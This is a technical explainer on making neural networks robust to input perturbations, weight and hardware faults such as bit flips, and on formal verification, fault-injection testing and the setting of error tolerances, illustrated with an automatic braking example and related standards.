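Each input in the task has many large numbers, all +1 or −1, and one tiny number. The sign of the tiny number always gives the right label, so an ordinary classifier can use it alone. A small perturbation can set this number to zero, so a tolerant classifier has to use the large numbers. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of large numbers, and seeing some entries gives no information about the others.

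With one million training examples, the construction uses 26 large numbers, which have about 67 million combinations. The examples cover at most one combination in 64, and the classifier does no better than chance on the rest, so its accuracy under perturbation is below 51 percent on average. A classifier that contained the whole table would always be correct and would tolerate any perturbation smaller than 1.

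Real images contain faint clues to their class. Prach and Lampert found that networks can classify CIFAR-10 images well using directions in which the data vary very little. A small perturbation can overwrite these clues, so a tolerant network has to learn from the remaining, harder ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a similar explanation of why training for tolerance can seem to use data inefficiently.

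Prach and Lampert report that networks with bounded layers can fit their training images even when the loss requires tolerance to input changes, but do much worse on new images. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

Generating images is an easy way to get more training data. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the same LipNeXt network at radius 36/255 from 73.2 to 79.2 percent. A version with twice as many weights reached 81.7 percent certified accuracy and 92.7 percent clean accuracy. Without the generated images, enlarging the network on CIFAR-10 eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

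### Comparing the methods

The accuracies of LipNeXt and the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a Euclidean norm of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 36/255. The second figure for adversarial training also measures accuracy only under known attacks.

Bounded layers suit a system that needs a guarantee within milliseconds, if its designers can train a new image network. Smoothing suits a classifier whose architecture cannot change and whose users can wait for a result. Adversarial training makes failures harder to find, which may be enough when a failure is not dangerous.

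| Method | Guarantee | Cost of running | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded layers, ordinary loss | Always holds, but the radius may be close to zero | One run | Depends on the layers |
| Bounded layers, margin loss | Always holds within the certified radius | One run | CIFAR-10: 92.7% clean, 81.7% certified at 36/255. ImageNet: 57.0% clean, 41.2% certified at 36/255 |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with high probability, typically above 99.9% | Thousands to tens of thousands of runs | Grows with the amount of noise |
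| Adversarial training | None | One run, but training steps cost about nine times as much | CIFAR-10: 93.7% clean, 73.7% under known attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value |

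## Designing and training networks to withstand weight and hardware faults

Voting over noisy copies of an image doesn't protect against a damaged weight, because every run uses the same damaged weight. Engineers mainly deal with faults in weights and hardware by training a network to be less sensitive to small weight errors, keeping a large error from spreading, or detecting a fault and repairing it.

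### Training with noise in the weights

The simplest way to prepare a network for weight errors is to add random ones during training. At each step, the program draws a random change U, computes the gradient at W + U and uses it to update W. Over many steps, this minimizes

the average of loss(W + U) over random U.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, minimizes the worst case instead:

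the maximum of loss(W + U) over all U with ‖U‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so the program takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This requires a second gradient at every training step, which roughly doubles the computation.

Both methods favour flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights move a little. For a single weight with the loss (a/2)w², where a is the curvature, random noise with standard deviation σ raises the average loss at the minimum by aσ²/2, and the worst change of size ρ raises it by aρ²/2. At a minimum with a tenth of the curvature, both increases are a tenth as large.

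A common objection is that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. The earlier network multiplies its input by u and v and has the loss (uv − 1)², so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. But if each weight has an independent random error with standard deviation 0.1, the average loss is 0.02 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second. If the errors are 10 percent of each weight instead, the average loss is 0.02 for both pairs.

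This is a serious problem for the theory that flat minima do better on new data, since the two networks give the same answers. It matters less for fault tolerance, because the hardware determines which scale is relevant. If the hardware's errors have a fixed size, (1, 1) is the safer choice.

### Results on simulated analog chips

Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. This saves energy, but variations between cells perturb the weights. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added noise in proportion to the largest weight in the same filter (a group of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output), so rescaling a filter can't make the noise less harmful. Their version of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) still uses a fixed radius ρ, so the objection about scale applies to it.

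They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ordinary training gave 79.3 percent accuracy without noise. The table shows percent accuracy when the test noise is a fraction σ of the largest weight, with the best training settings they found for each column.

| Training method | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
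| Ordinary | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise, constant | 77.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| Random noise, rising | 78.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| SAM, constant | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
| SAM, rising | 79.5 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 60.2 |

SAM did better than training with random noise when the noise was weak, but worse when it was strong. Large values of ρ quickly push the weights into very flat regions where the gradient is tiny, so training stalls before the loss is low. With ρ = 0.8, accuracy at σ = 0.07 was only 19 percent. "Rising" schedules, which increase the perturbation from zero with the square of the training time, reduce this problem. With them, the best final ρ was 1.0 instead of 0.3.

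Jacobson and colleagues found that training with stronger noise than the network would face in use gave better results at every noise level they tested. Earlier work on analog chips had assumed that the two levels should match. With noise of σ = 0.07 in use, accuracy was 59.4 percent after training at 0.07 and 61.4 percent after training at 0.08. That difference is smaller than the variation between noise samples, but it fits a bound that Jacobson and colleagues prove on the loss for new data, in which one term shrinks as the training noise grows. Training at 0.08 also lowered accuracy without noise to 77.1 percent.

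They then simulated two kinds of analog memory. With SONOS flash cells, which had small errors, accuracy was 79.3 percent with ordinary training, 80.8 percent with SAM and 79.0 percent with random noise. With resistive memory, which had errors about ten times as large, the best results were 65.6 percent with ordinary training, 68.4 percent with SAM and 74.3 percent with random noise. An engineer therefore needs to know roughly how large the hardware's errors are before choosing a training method.

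### Penalizing influential neurons

A designer can also penalize sensitivity to neuron crashes directly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add to the loss the term

λ · Σ (yᵢ · ∂loss/∂yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the output of neuron *i* and λ sets the strength. This is their variance formula without the crash probability. If we treat the output as the loss, the sum is 0.001 for the network that averages 1,000 inputs and 1 for the network that uses only one of them, so the penalty favours spreading the computation. Further terms keep the weights of a layer balanced, make neighbouring neurons similar and limit the largest weight.

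In small tests, networks trained with the penalty were about as tolerant as those trained with dropout. Dropout is simpler, so the penalty's main advantage is that it makes the network fit the assumptions behind the guarantee.

### Why small-noise training does not cover a flipped exponent bit

Training with noise makes the loss flat only near the trained weights. Suppose the largest weight in a filter is 1 and the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.08. Flipping the top exponent bit of a bf16 weight of 0.5 changes it by about 2 × 10³⁹ standard deviations. Flatness near the original value does not constrain the loss that far away.

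In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) show that errors in the top exponent bits do much more damage than errors in the sign and mantissa bits. They flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of the language model Llama-3.2-1B and tested it on science questions with four options. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits had little effect until about one such bit in 100,000 was wrong. When they flipped only top exponent bits, accuracy fell to near guessing in 10 out of 100 trials at an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in one out of 100 at an average of 0.15.

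The damage also depends on the value that the faulty weight multiplies, as in the first-order estimate. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traces several severe failures of the small language model OPT-125M to weights that multiply one internal value of about 6. Neighbouring values mostly lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights does at least 30 times as much damage as the same error in a weight that multiplies a typical neighbouring value.

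### Limiting values to their normal range

A program can keep one huge value from ruining the output by recording the range of each intermediate value in normal operation and clipping anything outside it. For the input (1, 0.5), the two-layer network from earlier sections has intermediate values (3, 0.5) and scores (3, 1). If a flipped bit turns the 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the second layer doubles it, the score overflows to infinity and the answer changes. But if the recorded maximum for that intermediate value is 1.2, the program clips the faulty value to 1.2, the scores become (3, 2.4) and the answer stays the same.

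If the normal range had extended to 2, clipping would have given scores of (3, 4) and the wrong answer, so clipping limits the damage but doesn't guarantee the right answer. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound requires a limit on a faulty neuron's output. ReLU has no such limit, but clipping provides one.

Clipping has no effect on wrong values inside the normal range. In the simulation of a defective GPU described earlier, half of the wrong values were zeros, which lie inside nearly every range. NaN needs a separate check, because a comparison between NaN and a limit is never true.

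*FT-Transformer* (2025) reports that restricting values in this way in a transformer's attention layers added 14.3 percent to the running time on average with 1,024 hidden dimensions, compared with 62.5 percent for duplicate execution.

### Error-correcting memory

GPU memory typically has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. Ko and colleagues explain that the usual code, besides handling single and double flips, detects about 99.6 percent of larger errors. When the code detects an error it can't correct, the program usually has to stop and restart from a checkpoint. Meta had 72 such interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 GPUs, an average of one every 18 hours.

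RangeGuard uses the same 16 bits to protect the approximate size of each value instead of its exact bits. One of its maps has four ranges, each with a replacement value:

| Range | Replacement |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 and above | 8 |

If a fault turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the value moves from the lowest range to the highest. The check bits identify the original range, and the memory controller returns 0.5. If the original value was 1.9, the controller also returns 0.5. That is wrong by 1.4, but much less harmful than leaving the value at 1.7 × 10³⁸. A change from 0.5 to 0.75 is not corrected because the value stays in the same range. A flipped sign is not corrected either, because the simplest version of the map uses only the exponent.

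In simulations, Llama-3.2-1B with RangeGuard withstood one flipped bit in a million and lost little accuracy at one in 100,000. Without protection, the model collapsed in most trials at one in a billion. The method would require a new memory controller. Like ordinary error correction, it misses arithmetic errors.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can catch arithmetic errors without repeating the whole calculation. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this pair gives

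1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

These must equal the row sums of C, and they do, since 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. If a faulty circuit returns 54 instead of 50, the second row sum is 97, which is 4 too high. By the same check on columns, the second column sum is also 4 too high, so the error is in the entry where that row and column meet. Subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it.

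Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, but multiplying one of them by the row sums of the other takes only a million. *FT-Transformer* tested an improved checksum on attention layers with 16,000 input tokens in total and found that it added 10.5 percent to the running time on average.

Checksums miss errors that cancel within a sum, although a column check may catch errors that cancel within a row. Because of rounding, two correct sums rarely match exactly, so the program has to allow a small difference, and it misses errors below that limit. Checksums also miss a weight that was already wrong when the program computed the sums, and they do not cover operations such as softmax.

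*ReaLM* (2025), a study of checksums for language models, assumes that error-correcting codes handle memory faults, and it excludes permanent faults as relatively easy to detect. ByteDance's experience contradicts the assumption about permanent faults, since most of its defective GPUs passed their tests before deployment.

### Copies combined by the median

Running several copies of a network and taking the median of their outputs can keep a fault in one copy from corrupting the result. Suppose three copies output 0.98, 1.01 and, because of a flipped bit, 1.7 × 10³⁸. The mean is 5.7 × 10³⁷, but the median is 1.01. The median is badly wrong only if at least two copies are wrong in the same direction. If each copy fails independently 1 percent of the time, this happens at most 0.03 percent of the time.

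El-Mhamdi and colleagues strengthen their guarantees by taking the median output of several copies of a network. If a single copy has less than a one-in-three chance of exceeding the allowed error, the median's chance of exceeding it falls exponentially as they add copies. In a test on MNIST, they required the loss to rise by less than 0.009, with a failure probability of at most one in 100,000. Their algorithm chose 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its hidden layer. If the average effect of the faults exceeds the limit, the algorithm reports that the goal is infeasible, because more copies would not lower the average.

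The calculation assumes independent faults. If engineers make three copies from a damaged weight file, all three give the same wrong output, so the median is wrong too. Copies that run on the same defective GPU can also fail together. Suppose each copy still fails 1 percent of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects all three. The median then fails about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as with independent faults. Separate GPUs and separately verified weight files reduce this risk, but all the copies still share any weakness the network learned in training.

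### Checking a language model with a fixed prompt

Three copies of a large language model need three times the memory of one. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a single copy by giving it a fixed test prompt and generating one token. Any difference between the numbers in the last layer and the values stored from the undamaged model means that something has changed.

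The tests used ten versions of language models with 1 to 30 billion weights, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. The ranges in the table cover all ten. The extra time assumes a check after every reply of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of test prompt (tokens) | Flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
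| 1,000 | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate above 94 percent for 200 tokens, but five of the ten models had rates below that. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

After detecting a fault, LM-Fix clears the cache and tests again. If the difference remains, it finds the faulty layer, then the rows and columns that contain the wrong weights, and calculates the original values from stored sums. It treats the bits of each weight as an integer to avoid rounding errors in the repair. The stored data takes up 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's memory. With it, LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

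The comparison requires the undamaged model to produce exactly the same numbers each time, so a server with varying batches would need batch-invariant kernels or a separate run for the test. The test may also miss a momentary error that affects a user's request but disappears before the test runs. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) points out that a fixed prompt might not use every part of the model.

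### Finding a faulty block without a clean copy

BitFlipScope can find the damaged part of a language model even when no clean copy is available. For each block in turn, it multiplies the result that the block adds to its input by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures the change in loss on a set of test questions. Strengthening a damaged block raises the loss sharply and weakening it lowers the loss, while scaling a healthy block changes the loss much less. The program flags blocks for which the change in loss is far outside the usual variation.

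Karamat and colleagues damaged four blocks in each of two Llama models, one at a time, and the method found all eight damaged blocks. It raised no false alarm on an undamaged model. With eight factors and 32 blocks, a search takes 256 runs through the test questions, though the researchers think 64 would be enough. The search is too slow to run after every reply but reasonable after another check has raised an alarm.

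The program repairs the model by switching off the damaged block. On MMLU, one flipped bit reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 61 to 3.2 percent, and switching off the block raised it to 51 percent. The larger model's accuracy fell from 69 to 3.9 percent and recovered to 56 percent. If a clean copy is available, replacing the damaged weights restores full accuracy. Karamat and colleagues chose bits that do great damage, so these results do not show whether the method can find a flip with subtler effects.

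### Reliable computation from noisy neurons

All these repairs depend on some reliable hardware to run the check, compute the median or store the reference values. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that digital circuits don't strictly need such hardware. If each component's probability of failing is below some threshold, a circuit can repeat every value three times and take majority votes, even though the voting components are also faulty. Repeating the process reduces the error as far as desired.

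Averaging N neurons with independent analog noise of standard deviation σ reduces the noise to σ/√N, so each tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many neurons. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a more efficient code, based on cells in the mammalian brain that represent an animal's position.

This grid code represents a number by its position within several repeating cycles. With cycle lengths of 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 is two thirds of the way through a cycle of 3, three fifths through a cycle of 5 and one seventh through a cycle of 7. To decode these positions, or phases, the network scores every candidate x by

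Σ cos(2π(x/λⱼ − φⱼ)),

where λⱼ is the length of a cycle and φⱼ is the phase in it. Without noise, the number 8 scores 3. If only the numbers from 0 to 14 are allowed, the next best are 2 and 14, which score 1.93. The number 8 still scores highest if every phase is off by up to 0.05. Cycles of 3 and 5 would be enough to tell these 15 numbers apart, so the cycle of 7 is redundant and serves to correct errors.

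Zlokapa and colleagues prove that a network of noisy neurons can carry out any logical formula with N gates, with a total error probability of at most ε. It needs a number of neurons of the order of N·log(N/ε). The neurons that decode and correct the phases are noisy too. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each neuron's output has independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation below a threshold σ₀.
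- Each connection fails with a probability below a threshold p₀.
- The number of connections into each neuron has a fixed limit.

In their simulations, a code with 10 cycles and 3,000 repetitions worked with noise of up to about 1.4 and connection failure rates of up to about 0.7. They estimate that both values are about 0.5 in real neurons. The proof concerns networks built for the purpose, so it does not show that ordinary training would find such a code. It also doesn't cover a defect shared by many neurons, or an error as large as 10³⁸, which normally distributed noise would practically never produce.

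### Turning large errors into missing connections

A chip can discard any result that fails a check and rely on the network's training to make it tolerate the missing result. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) simulates a low-voltage chip that saves energy but makes arithmetic errors. The chip checks results by comparing remainders. For example, 7 and 8 leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 5. The product of these remainders is 6, which leaves 1, as does the correct product, 56. A wrong result of 57 leaves 2 and fails the check. A wrong result of 61 would pass because it also leaves 1, so this kind of check uses several divisors.

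In one design, a chip checks the running sum after every four multiplications and drops those four products if the check fails. An error of any size then has the same effect as four missing connections, which a network can learn to tolerate. McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of language models, with up to about a billion weights each, while randomly dropping blocks of four products. These models lost almost no capacity until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training. Ordinary models deteriorated as soon as any faults occurred, and longer training made them more fragile.

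Models trained at higher fault rates need more text to reach the same performance. The simulated chip also uses reliable hardware for operations such as normalization, though matrix products account for more than 99 percent of the arithmetic in large models.

McCourt and colleagues measure a model's useful capacity by the size of the fault-free model that would perform equally well. As models grow, this capacity first falls and then rises as a fraction of their actual size. They conjecture that if the fault rate is below a threshold, this fraction stays above a fixed minimum at any model size, as it would with an efficient error-correcting code. Testing this would require much larger models than they trained.

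## Setting an output tolerance and checking that it holds

Suppose a car's automatic braking system uses a network to estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. The main hazard is an overestimate, which makes the car brake too late. The largest error the system can accept depends on the car and the road, so an engineer starts with those and derives the network's output tolerance from them.

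### From stopping distance to an error limit

A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a after a delay t needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, this is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Suppose the controller brakes when the estimated distance falls to 40 metres, and the car should stop at least 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle. The network can then overestimate the distance by at most 3 metres. If it overestimates by 10 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

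On a wet road that limits deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so braking at 40 metres is too late even if the network's distance estimate is perfect. The controller would have to brake at 55 metres to allow the same 3 metres of error in the estimate. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which usually does less harm, so the engineer can set a looser limit on underestimates.

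### Dividing the limit

Let g(x) be the true distance for an exact image x, f the original network, f_q its quantized copy and f̃ that copy with a fault. If δ is the sensor noise, the triangle inequality gives

|f̃(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ |f̃(x + δ) − f_q(x + δ)| + |f_q(x + δ) − f(x + δ)| + |f(x + δ) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)|.

The terms on the right are the effects of the fault, quantization and sensor noise, and the original network's own error. The engineer can divide the 3 metres among them in any way that adds up, for example:

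| Source of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Original network on exact images | 1.5 m |
| Sensor noise | 0.8 m |
| Faults | 0.5 m |
| Quantization | 0.2 m |

The share of the tolerance allotted to quantization leaves little room. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.25 apart, so storing the final estimate in bf16 can alone shift it by up to 0.125 metres.

The noise share is harder to guarantee. Noise that moves every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by one brightness step has a Euclidean norm of 1.5. To keep the shift below 0.8 metres for every change of that size, the network would need a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.53 metres per unit. But removing the distant pedestrian in the earlier example changes the image by only 4.3, so the network's estimate could change by at most 2.3 metres, and the network could hardly detect the pedestrian. The engineer therefore needs either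 a guarantee for a smaller set of inputs or a probability for realistic noise.

### Proving a bound for a set of inputs

Formal verification treats the network and the required property as mathematical constraints and searches for an input that violates the property. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

In the two-layer network from earlier sections, let both inputs vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The first score is then at least 2.7 and the second at most 2.2, which proves that the network always chooses the first answer in this range. If the inputs vary between 0.75 and 1.25, the proof fails, and the input (0.75, 1.25) is a counterexample because it gives scores of 2.25 and 2.5.

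This case is easy because both ReLUs always pass their values on, so the scores are linear in the inputs. If a ReLU is on for some inputs in the set and off for others, the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately. Each such ReLU can double the number of combinations, as with the exact Lipschitz constant. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample can be confirmed by running the network once, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

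The Reluplex verifier avoids most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output values be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks' weights take up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

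Reluplex proved for 42 of the networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks and timed out on four. These proofs took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex also found an input on which one network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this difference, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

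Proof time can rise steeply with the size of the input set. Around one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the max norm alters the advice, and 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### What verifiers can handle now

Newer verifiers run on GPUs, bound each layer's output with linear functions, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, giving proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182.

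The competition's networks had up to 138 million weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change, while one set of image transformers had only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. Even networks trained to be certifiable can be difficult. The organizers describe a test of six such image networks on 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, in which α,β-CROWN left 5 percent of the problems unresolved overall and 14 percent for one network. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size, so an engineer has to run it before deployment.

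One set of competition problems closely resembles the braking example. A generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, its distance and four that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator throughout a small range of the five numbers. Searching over five inputs is much easier than searching over thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a real road may look different.

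A verifier can also check quantization, because the rounded weights are fixed. The engineer combines the original and quantized networks into one problem, gives both the same input, and checks whether their estimates can differ by more than 0.2 metres. This problem has about twice as many ReLUs as the original network alone. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for stating properties, allows several networks in one problem.

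### Weights that are not known exactly

Faults and analog chips make the weights uncertain. The engineer must then check whether any combination of allowed input and weights within stated ranges can produce an unsafe output. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real-number solution. That problem is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and probably harder.

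The difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns. With fixed weights, a layer multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers, which gives linear expressions. With uncertain weights, two layers with weights w₁ and w₂ turn an input of 1 into w₁·w₂, so checking whether the output can be exactly 1 means solving w₁·w₂ = 1. Larger networks can encode whole systems of such equations. The difficulty remains even in networks without ReLUs, where the usual questions about inputs can be solved quickly.

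More precise hardware does not remove this worst-case difficulty. The problem is just as hard when the ranges shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. However, Wurm's proof uses weights that two connections share, as in convolutional layers. The complexity is unknown when each connection has its own independent range, or when only one weight is faulty.

The result implies that engineers cannot simply add the weights as extra inputs to a verifier built for linear constraints. Methods that compute bounds over ranges of weights still work, but they may fail to show whether a network is safe.

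Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that some verification problems are hard without depending on exact coincidences between weights, which a little random noise would destroy. The proof turns a logical formula with *m* clauses into a network with about four ReLUs per clause. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the network's highest possible output is at least *m*/60 above a threshold. If every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses, it is at least *m*/60 below the threshold.

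Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight can move the maximum across the threshold. The probability of this is at most e^(−m/8), where m is the number of clauses, or 0.03 percent for 64 clauses. A verifier that was always right and fast on average after such noise would therefore give a fast randomized method for problems widely believed to have none. The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

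### Counting failures in random trials

Random tests don't need a mathematical model of the network. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small *p*. This chance is about 5 percent when pn is 3. An engineer who sees no failures can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If engineers change the network after a failure, they need a new set of trials, because the old ones tested a different network.

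Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A network that processes 20 images per second makes 72,000 estimates an hour, so at this failure rate it would fail about once every 14 hours of driving. The engineer also can't get 3 million independent trials from 42 hours of video, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. Separate drives towards different obstacles are closer to independent trials, but they take much longer to collect.

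Engineers use fault injection to test tolerance to hardware faults. Each trial introduces a random fault, such as a flipped bit in a weight, and fails if the distance estimate moves by more than the 0.5 metres allowed. If 30,000 independent trials produce no failure, at most about one fault in 10,000 is dangerous. If the hardware also has at most one fault per 10,000 hours, dangerous faults occur at most about once in 100 million hours. A network with bf16 weights and no limits on its intermediate values would probably fail this test early because of flips in the top exponent bit.

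The bound applies only to the mixture of faults and images in the test, so a test with random bit flips does not cover defective arithmetic circuits.

For a small network, an engineer can test every single-bit flip in the weights instead of a sample. One of the aircraft networks has about 13,000 weights, so if each has 32 bits, this takes about 416,000 runs for one input. Testing every pair of flips would take about 87 billion runs.

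### Measuring error as noise increases

A robustness curve shows how a network's error grows with the amount of input noise. To draw one, Levene and Harris add random noise to the inputs many times and find a value that the average squared error stays below in 95 percent of trials. They repeat this at increasing noise levels and divide each result by the error without noise. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights.

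Small networks were tested on five data sets, with noise measured as a fraction of each input's standard deviation. With noise in every numeric input, the error doubled at a noise level of 0.05 for a network that predicts cancer death rates, 0.15 for MNIST digits and 0.30 for breast cancer diagnosis. For heart disease, the error had not quite doubled at 1.0, the highest level tested.

Levene and Harris also rank the curves by shape after removing their vertical scale. This ranking puts the cancer death network first, even though its error doubled at a lower noise level than the other four networks' errors did. The network is also weak evidence for a general claim, since its data set has 31 points and they tested it on its training points. For safety purposes, the noise level at which the error reaches a stated limit is more useful than the ranking.

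An average squared error can also hide dangerous cases. If 1 percent of distance estimates are wrong by 10 metres and the rest are exact, the average squared error is 1 square metre. Its square root is 1 metre, which looks acceptable against a limit of 3 metres. For the braking network, the engineer should plot the share of estimates that are too high by more than 3 metres. Even that curve only describes the effect of random noise and doesn't bound the error from the worst perturbation.

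### When the checker is wrong

A verifier or certifier is a program and can have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier based on Lipschitz constants. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the last layer. The network's function stayed essentially the same, but a bug made the certifier compute a far smaller Lipschitz constant. This error produced the false certificates mentioned earlier, and the researchers found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 test digits.

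The program also certified any output whose scores were all equal, even though it had no margin. When weights were very small, floating-point rounding gave a Lipschitz constant of zero, which made every radius appear safe. The program estimated spectral norms with the power method, which can underestimate them.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes with exact fractions and used a program verifier to prove that its code meets its specification. However, a proof about exact arithmetic does not cover a network that runs in floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can make that certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images.

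The paper's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. If the computed output is always within *d* of the exact one, an input change of size ε can move the computed output by at most Lε + 2d. The bound *d* must hold for every input within the radius, and the certifier must also rule out overflow.

Verifiers that search for counterexamples have similar problems. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case, while an early version of another program had 955.

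A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists is much harder. The competition includes problems with answers known in advance, which can expose a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues also hope to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer can compare the results of several independent verifiers and test the network as it will run in the car.

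### What laws and standards ask for

Laws and standards mostly let the developer set the tolerance. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers will have to declare the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. It also does not apply directly to the braking network or the aircraft networks, because cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

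The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning calls a model stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Robustness is broader and includes performance in adverse conditions. The definition of stability has the same form as the braking requirement, with one limit for the input change and another for the output change, but the developer has to justify both.

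The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its second part explains how to use the formal methods. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, developers derive the requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. Neither document sets a general limit, such as 3 metres or one failure in a million, because the right limit depends on the speed, the brakes and the road.
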